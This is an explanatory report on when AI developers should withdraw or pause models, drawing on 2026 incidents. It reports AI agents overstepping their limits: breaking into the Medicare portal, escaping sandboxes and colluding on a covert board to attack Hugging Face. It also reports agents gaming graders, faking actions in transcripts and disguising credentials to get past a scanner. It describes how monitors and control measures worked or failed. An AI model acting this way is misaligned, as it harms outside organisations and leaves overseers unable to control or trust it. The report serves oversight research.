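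A later lawsuit concerns the period after the protesters got GPT-4o back. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, died on 12 February 2026, one day before the model's retirement. Her parents allege that GPT-4o advised her to reduce and then stop her epilepsy medication and to hide this from her doctors, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. If the allegation is true, restoring the model did harm that was much harder to see in August than subscribers' anger.

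Users protested again despite two weeks' notice. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, and daily posts peaked around the February retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said that nothing else could replace it. People who used the hashtag wanted the model back, so these figures describe the protesters, not ChatGPT's users in general. More than 20,000 people also signed petitions, but this time OpenAI did not give in.

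OpenAI staggered the retirement. Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and outside developers could still reach an older version through the API. Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API model that matched ChatGPT's GPT-4o, and that the latest fixed version left dated from November 2024, before the sycophantic updates. Three days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were already trying to build their own replacements.

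## Infrastructure failures: the Medicare portal and the outages of November 2026

The first condition in the 2023 footnote is that a model proves unreliable or insecure in critical infrastructure. This covers several different events. The model may break into a system or damage it. It may fail while the system's operators depend on it, as a pump or a database might. Or it may only produce information, such as a way to exploit a software flaw, that leads other people to attack the system or change it in a hurry.

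Withdrawing a model stops it from breaking into anything else. If operators depend on the model, they also lose the work it was doing for them. Withdrawal comes too late if the danger lies in information that people already have.

### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, had a website where researchers could look up aggregate statistics. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of the site's server.

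Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, deleted data or kept a way back in.

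Nobody had asked the agent to break into the portal. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said it chose to "scale the fence" when it could not get certain information from the portal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also called the impact "relatively minor", which seems fair because the portal was an old standalone system and Medicare itself was not compromised.

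The delay in disclosing the break-in was more serious. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched through billions of training and evaluation runs, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare incident. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later and 12 weeks after the break-in, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

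OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes him as saying that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". In testimony covered by Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he explained that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. A withdrawal trigger therefore cannot rely only on reports from the infrastructure operator, which may not know that anything has happened. By the time Kwon testified, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents.

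No trigger for withdrawing a released model would have applied here, because the agent ran on an unreleased model inside OpenAI, without the safeguards that public models usually have. OpenAI could only have stopped the run or cut its internet access, and in June no alarm prompted it to do either. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and that an alarm goes off if one misuses the internet. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this let the company tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 12 weeks, but the alarm did not prevent the hack.

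Even with good monitoring, the outcome would have depended on the choice of signal. A trigger based on outages or harmed patients would not have fired, because nothing went down and nobody was hurt. If the trigger had instead been a model running commands on someone else's server without permission, it would have fired while the agent was doing so and given OpenAI a reason to check whether its released models do the same when a website denies them access.

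### A coding tool at Amazon Web Services

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had suffered at least two outages involving its own AI coding tools. In the longer one, in December 2025, engineers let a tool called Kiro change a live system. Kiro deleted the environment it was working on in order to rebuild it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

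Amazon disputed the account and blamed user error. It said an engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have had, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one region of China. Amazon denied that the second incident had affected AWS customers.

Both explanations of the December outage can be true. The permissions explain why Kiro was able to delete a working environment, but not why it did so. If the permissions were the main fault, the right correction is a restriction, such as requiring a second person to approve changes to live systems, which Amazon said it had introduced. Withdrawing Kiro from every customer would have interrupted much sound work to prevent an error that a narrower rule could stop. To justify more than a restriction, Amazon would need to know how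 often Kiro makes destructive changes compared with human engineers, which one or two incidents cannot show.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs roughly 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation, which supports it, had known since 2024 about an underlying weakness in how PHP manages memory, but had found no way to exploit or fix it. On 30 July 2026 Calif, a Californian security company, began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools at the foundation's request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that a Calif researcher found an exploitable flaw on 11 August and that OpenAI's researchers found it the same day.

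Researchers at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, separately used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to study PHP's memory errors and turn them into working attacks, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026). Two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without a password.

PHP's developers published the fixes on 21 October, after a two-month joint effort. The same day the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect America's government networks, urged everyone to patch. NSA (2026) recommended that organisations unable to update immediately take the affected system offline. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Cloudflare, which shields websites from attack, counted tens of thousands of attempts to use the flaws in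 the first 45 minutes and millions within a day or so.

Here a model's output changed what other people did to infrastructure. A trigger based on capability could have fired in August, when GPT-5.6 Sol helped turn a weakness that human experts had been unable to exploit into a practical attack on much of the web. But withdrawing the model then would not have erased what Calif had learned, and Google's model would have remained available. Withdrawal would also have taken a tool away from the people preparing the repair. Wiz, for instance, used AI to test the patches.

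Giving defenders early access, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed, fits this case better than withdrawal, although there is a reasonable argument for keeping such models from the public. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz told WIRED that no human attacker could have used the bug, which suggests that AI created much of the danger it then helped to remove. If so, withholding the models might have left the flaws harmless for years. But every developer with a comparable model, including developers of open-weight models, would have had to withhold it too. Amazon also detected attempted attacks before the flaws became public, and it did not know how the attackers had learned of them.

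### Four outages in six days

On 12 November, Microsoft 365 customers lost access to email, Teams and other services. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributed this to a hidden Windows defect on the gateway servers that carry traffic to its email service. The defect caused trouble only when three conditions coincided: some servers were out of service, Teams traffic had moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. At the worst point, more than 80% of the affected servers were unresponsive, according to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026).

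The next afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. A contractor, L3Harris, had been replacing an old copper connection with fibre at a remote site in Arkansas. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which destabilised older equipment in 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres. The disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers.

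Banking services failed on 16 November. According to Mother Jones, JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug in on-premises hardware" and said the failure had nothing to do with a cyberattack.

On 17 November the NSA's internal network for classified information went offline. This is the only one of the four outages that an official publicly tied to a flaw found with AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on Fox Business that systems had failed to restart as expected after staff patched PHP (CBS News, *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*). The NSA mentioned only a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Both statements can be true, since staff could have installed the patch during planned maintenance. But Clayton dated the PHP update to about ten days earlier, when the main fixes were almost four weeks old. He may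 have meant a later update or misremembered.

The official explanations for the Microsoft, FAA and Chase outages name no AI model, so a developer would have had nothing to withdraw. AI contributed indirectly to the NSA outage. Researchers used models to find flaws, which led to patches, and a patched system did not come back online. Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon on 17 November would not have removed the flaws or the need to patch them. The NSA needed a better way to test and reverse its own updates.

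### Was there a common cause?

Some security experts thought hurried patching linked the outages. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security explained the mechanism in The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026). AI finds critical flaws quickly and cheaply, so more of them need immediate repair. Emergency patches then go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official who now works for an investment firm, agreed that patching on this scale can cause problems.

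The journalist and security expert Nicole Perlroth listed the four outages in a post that NDTV reproduced, and predicted a period of cascading failures. But she also said that what she was hearing was consistent with faulty updates.

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the government had no evidence that the incidents were related or that an attacker had caused them. Clayton told Congress much the same, according to Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures*. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also doubted that AI-based attacks were responsible and thought the NSA outage looked like an update gone wrong.

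The two sides were partly answering different questions. Either an attack or a rush to patch could have been a common cause, and the officials were mostly denying an attack. Rubio himself said that companies' patching sometimes causes short-term disruption. Yet the patching theory explains only one of the four outages well. Microsoft introduced its defect in July, three months before the PHP emergency, and the FAA's contractor was replacing a copper line that was due to be discontinued. Staff overworked by patching might have handled other maintenance badly, but that is a guess.

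The growth in known flaws is real, though the available figures measure different things.

| Measure | Figure | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws publicly disclosed in 2026, as of November | 100,000 | VulnCheck, a threat intelligence firm |
| Flaws among these that attackers are known to have exploited | 1,363 | VulnCheck |
| All flaws discovered, compared with a year earlier | About twice as many | VulnCheck |
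| High-severity and critical flaws, January to October, compared with a year earlier | About three times as many | Perlroth |
| Flaws Microsoft addressed in November | More than 1,200, nearly 20 times the figure for November 2025 | Qualys, a security firm |

Known attacks involved only about 1.4% of the disclosed flaws. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, told Reuters in a report carried by The Indian Express that AI tends to find exotic bugs that are hard for attackers to use. A trigger that fired whenever a model found a serious flaw would therefore fire constantly, mostly for flaws that nobody exploits. A more useful signal would be a working attack on widely used software for which no patch exists. Even then, the first response should be to warn the software's maintainers and limit who can use the capability.

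### Why it takes so long to find the cause

The public explanations changed for weeks. Microsoft gave its first account within four days, as Kelly reported in *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Charles Lamanna, the executive who explained the failure, attributed the missing server capacity to an unrelated problem the day before. The company's formal report, eight days after the outage, attributed it to planned maintenance instead.

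The FAA outage took longer to diagnose, although the router's location was known. On 15 November officials still had not found the root cause. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router's manufacturer, said the device had worked "as it was configured to by the installer", according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*. On 30 November L3Harris, the installer, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The next day the head of the FAA told Congress of a bad installation, complicated by an undetected defect in the fibre line. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) adds that the transportation secretary then asked for an independent investigation and accused L3Harris of failing to hand over network logs, which the company denied.

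Several obstacles in these cases would also slow an investigation of an AI model. A failure may occur only under a combination of conditions, so each component passes its tests alone. The companies that hold the evidence may be liable for the damage. A model's operator sees its own requests and the resulting actions, but the developer may hold the only records of what happened inside the service. In the Medicare case, much depended on whether the developer was willing to investigate.

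It can take days to establish whether an attack has succeeded. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) noted that two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, claimed to have seen successful attacks after the PHP flaws became public, then retracted the claims. CISA listed the flaws as actively exploited, but its definition includes failed attempts. Anyone writing a withdrawal trigger based on "active exploitation" would need to specify whether failed attempts count.

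Before they knew the cause, L3Harris blocked the two sites that were flooding the network, and the FAA switched off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. A developer can act just as early with a model if the trigger for withdrawing it depends on a symptom, as in the antiviral scenario.

### How one model can fail everywhere at once

Operators normally protect themselves with spare equipment, assuming that two machines will rarely fail together. That assumption is wrong when the machines share a defect. Microsoft had two independent gateway systems, so that one could take over from the other. But when Teams switched to the gateway with the hidden defect, the extra traffic helped trigger that defect. As servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their work to the remaining servers, which had the same defect, and this made the outage worse.

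Customers of one AI model are in a similar position. A hospital, a bank and a power company may have bought their AI tools from different suppliers and still depend on the same weights. If an update makes the model misread a certain kind of instruction, all three can get wrong results within hours of each other, and running more copies of the model will not help. A newly discovered jailbreak could also work against all of them. The comparison has limits, because each operator gives the model different instructions and tools, so a fault might affect only some of them.

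Releasing an update gradually reduces this risk only if the fault appears early. Microsoft rolled out its faulty change worldwide over several weeks, and it caused no noticeable trouble for more than three months. The company's load tests had used different traffic patterns and mostly older, less powerful machines. A developer that tests a model on ordinary office work could similarly miss a fault that appears only during a grid emergency, when operators send long, unusual requests all at once.

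When counting failures, a developer should consider whether they occurred at unrelated companies. Three mistakes at one power company may come from that company's own software, but the same mistake at three unrelated companies on the same day suggests a fault in the model and would justify a lower threshold for acting. Only the developer, or a cloud partner serving the model, is likely to see all three. Operators would need a quick way to report failures to the developer, and the developer would need to know which accounts serve critical infrastructure.

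### Fallbacks, and the outage a withdrawal can cause

If an operator has no fallback, withdrawing a faulty model can cause the damage it was meant to prevent. The British services that went offline in October were safe from the PHP flaws but unavailable to the public. The NSA's patch was also a safety measure, and it helped bring down the network it was supposed to protect.

A fallback has to work without the component that failed. If a power company's backup assistant runs on the same model through another supplier, withdrawing the model removes both the main assistant and the backup. An older version of the model may contain the same fault, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. For an essential task, the operator may need ordinary software or trained staff who can do the work, perhaps more slowly. During the FAA failure, the agency stopped new departures, but some radio frequencies and radar feeds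 kept working, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. An operator that relies on AI could similarly decide in advance which tasks must continue and which can wait.

The fallback also needs enough capacity. If a developer withdraws a popular model, thousands of customers may turn to the same older version or the same competitor within minutes and overload it, much as the rerouted traffic overloaded Microsoft's servers. The developer can avoid this by withdrawing the model in stages, moving infrastructure operators first and limiting other customers until there is room. Staging makes sense when the model gives unreliable answers, but if it is attacking systems or leaking credentials, the developer may have to cut everyone off immediately. Operators then depend entirely on the preparations they have already made.

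Bringing a service back carries a similar risk. After the NSA's network was running again, the agency kept staggering employees' arrival times because it feared the system could not handle everyone signing on at once. A developer restoring a withdrawn model might readmit customers in groups for the same reason. Operators would have good reason to keep their fallbacks running until the restored model had handled a full day's load.

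## Agents acting together: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the model library Hugging Face. It is the best-documented case of the "dangerous interactions with other autonomous agents" that O'Brien and colleagues listed in 2023. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the outside account after six days at OpenAI's offices.

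### An unauthorised message board

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a known weakness and bring back some data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an environment meant to cut it off from the internet and from the other agents. OpenAI had switched off its safety classifiers so that the test would show the models' full ability.

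The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's report, 198 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents stuck on such a task looked for other ways to pass. The agents all used a shared service for installing software, and some noticed traces of other agents in it. On 8 July one agent started leaving messages there. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined in and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

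The agents soon divided up the work. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some agents with little budget left ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. METR concluded that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time.

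On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined to help their "peers". They ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

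### Missed warnings and a late attribution

The agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for others on the shared service |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
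| 5 July | OpenAI takes the shared service offline after finding that agents had gained administrator control |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 19 July | An alarm reveals unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
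| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and stops the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the connection public |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report showed that the company had missed some signals and failed to act on others. The alarm of 27 June was one of the signals it failed to act on. Staff traced the alarm to agents that were using the shared service as a message board, but they had to judge for themselves whether it mattered, and OpenAI began to write escalation rules for contact between agents only after the attack.

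The restart on 7 July was a different kind of mistake. Staff had repaired the software flaw and removed a login the agents shared. They had not removed the impossible tasks or changed the model, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the messages were. The agents had a new board within two days. OpenAI had treated the problem as a security hole, so its condition for resuming the tests did not cover the agents' behaviour.

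Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not whose it was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without identifying the model. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered the connection only because agents also attacked its own systems and set off the alarm of 19 July. While investigating that alarm, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, tracing the attack to OpenAI's model could have taken much longer than nine days.

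### What the agents wanted

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. At first the attack had looked like an attempt to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's technical report also describes them as looking for solutions.

METR's reading is more convincing, because within hours of starting the board the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they did not need to steal it. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show them how to get past this check. OpenAI had never built the check into its version of the test, so the flags the agents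 already had would have passed.

METR's evidence is limited because its researchers had only six days to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They could not rule out that Sol's account was misleading. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry and could redact non-public information. The motive matters for retraining a model, but the break-in at Hugging Face was the same under either explanation.

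### A research model and a released one

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate, and did not intend to release it. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

OpenAI withdrew the research model from its own staff. By 23 July it believed it had shut down the whole family of related models, but it then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July. A developer can overlook a running copy even when every copy is on its own machines.

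Sol stayed on the market. OpenAI argued that customers get a different system from the one tested, with classifiers, standing instructions and, in its coding product, a second model that can review risky actions. In OpenAI's own experiments, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. METR thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not test this. These points make a reasonable case against withdrawing Sol, since few of the attackers used it and all of them ran without its normal safeguards. They are weaker evidence about what customers' agents would do if many of them found a way to contact each other.

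### The earlier pause of a long-horizon model

On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack, OpenAI also published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a pause in the internal use of another unreleased model. That model was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry.

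Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one kept trying. In one case, staff asked it to improve the training of a small language model and post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The task's public instructions were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions and disguised a login credential to get past a scanner that had blocked it.

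OpenAI paused access after incidents like these. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after the model's return. Such a monitor follows one session at a time, so it would help more against a single agent that gradually breaks its rules than against a group in which one agent finds a credential, another tests it and a third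 uses it.

### The training pauses of August and September

OpenAI announced the first training pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, citing the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety policy. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026).

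OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks, and extend monitoring to more training runs. It kept its largest planned run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

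A few days before the announcement, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By early September, Anthropic had paused some training too. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies saw reinforcement learning as part of the problem, because it can reward a model for cheating. OpenAI had found in its own records that an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and that the training process rewarded the result.

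The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to have no live internet access, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. It tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its defences further. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it would not resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

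The incident also tested a rule from August. When a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff get an alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule is strong because doubt leads to a pause. But on 20 September the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

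OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, and disclosed this on 23 October. During the pause it set teams of agents to attack its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, reached the internet and found ways to communicate across the barriers between them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

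The September conditions were clearer than the August ones, because a company can check whether a gap is closed. But OpenAI did the checking itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents stop hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

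### Incidents in other tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

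AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and had given them live internet access to download tools, but it had not told them what they could and could not do online. AISI named this as a possible cause, as OpenAI noted in its account of the tests. The rate of about 8% of runs may partly reflect these unclear instructions, though permission to download tools does not plausibly include permission to invent people.

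Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one. Axios reported that Meta had also described agents escaping their sandboxes in internal tests. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

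Released models took part in some of these incidents, but none of the incidents began with a customer's agent. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the Hugging Face attack and the AISI runs, and Opus 4.7, which was already on sale, in Anthropic's incidents. Both models were being tested at the time, and Sol ran without its usual classifiers in both of its cases. The long-horizon model, the model that escaped on 20 September and the model that entered the Medicare portal were unreleased.

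### Why tests of single agents miss group behaviour

Part of the explanation is the number of agents. If each agent has a probability *p* of finding a way out of its sandbox, the probability that at least one of *n* agents finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a developer that tests 100 agents separately has about a 1% chance of seeing an escape. If it then runs 10,000 agents, the chance of at least one escape is about 63%. Once the agents can communicate, one that finds a way out can tell the others, and all of them can use it.

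The length of a test matters too. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to reach the message board. A short test of one agent alone would also not have shown how it responds to requests from other agents.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways for groups of agents to fail. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal get in each other's way. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals harm each other, for example by competing for a scarce resource. Collusion occurs when agents that should have stayed independent cooperate.

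The Hugging Face attack was mainly collusion, but the agents also had trouble coordinating. They duplicated work, quarrelled over shared equipment, and adopted signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other. Better communication reduces miscoordination but makes collusion easier. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this also taught them to collaborate through unofficial channels.

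*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) shows, in a harmless setting, that groups of agents can behave differently from individual agents. The experiment repeatedly paired language-model agents at random. Each agent picked a name from a short list and earned a reward if its partner picked the same one. Agents remembered only their own recent rounds, yet whole populations settled on a single name. Some populations consistently favoured particular names even when agents tested alone had shown no preference, so a developer that tested only single agents would not have predicted the bias.

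Resetting the agents between tests does not fully solve the problem, because they can leave things behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material on the shared service left over from the earlier break-in and used it to regain administrator access. A test of group behaviour therefore has to include the shared systems and whatever previous agents have stored there.

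### Circuit breakers in stock markets

American stock exchanges use a trigger that stops trading without anyone having to find out who caused a fall in prices or whether anyone broke a rule. If the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two levels do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. Trading stopped at the 7% level four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread.

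It can take years to find the cause of a market crash. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index was at one point down about 9%, but recovered most of the loss within the hour. Automated trading programs had been reacting to each other's sales. Almost five months later, American regulators published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, in which they found that prices in a key futures market began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in trading. In 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader with contributing to the crash.

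A circuit breaker's levels also have to be right. The market-wide breaker did not fire in 2010 because its first level was a 10% fall, and regulators later lowered it. China set its levels at 5% and 7% in January 2016. The breaker closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended it. Many analysts thought traders had rushed to sell before trading stopped, so the breaker may have made the falls worse.

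The equivalent for AI agents is to act on what the group does together. In the Hugging Face case, no single agent carried out the whole attack, and sorting out each one's role took weeks. OpenAI could have stopped all of them on 8 July without knowing those roles. The comparison is weaker for released models. An exchange controls all trading on its market and has one number to watch, while a developer sees only its own agents, which may be working with agents from other companies.

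### Signals that a developer could measure

Agents in a test that is supposed to keep them apart should exchange no messages, so the threshold can be very low. An alarm set to go off once ten agents had written to the same place would have done so on 8 July, more than two days before the first theft of data from Hugging Face. Any successful connection to the live internet would have been an equally clear signal. OpenAI says its new monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

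Counting messages is less useful when some contact between agents is normal, so a developer also needs to measure what the agents exchange. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. A trigger based on the overall rate would have missed this increase.

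The agents must not be able to edit the measurements. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked actions, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though METR found only small, obvious tests aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people. Network traffic records kept on a system the agents cannot reach would be safer evidence than an agent's own transcript.

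Customers often want their agents to cooperate, so developers need other signals for a released model. A developer could count how many unrelated accounts have agents approaching the same outside system within an hour, or using the same leaked credential. The threshold for the first count would have to allow for a system's usual traffic, because a popular website would attract many agents for innocent reasons. A shared credential is the better signal, because unrelated customers have no good reason to share one. Outside victims could also alert the developer if agents carried an identifier that named it, which would have spared Hugging Face days of uncertainty.

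OpenAI said in August that it was developing escalation triggers for attempts to cross security boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attacks on other companies' defences. The plan would set a response for each level of severity and state who can pause the activity and who can approve resuming it. The response has to apply to the agents themselves, because after OpenAI shut down the channel on 5 July, the agents it launched two days later built another.

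## A jump in cyber capability: GPT-6 Astra

The third condition in the 2023 footnote is a gain in capability in a sensitive field. O'Brien and colleagues gave no measure for it, but OpenAI has one for cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the top level of that measure, and two days later it began releasing the model.

### High and Critical

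OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The cybersecurity definitions refer to zero-day exploits, attacks on flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about.

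| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
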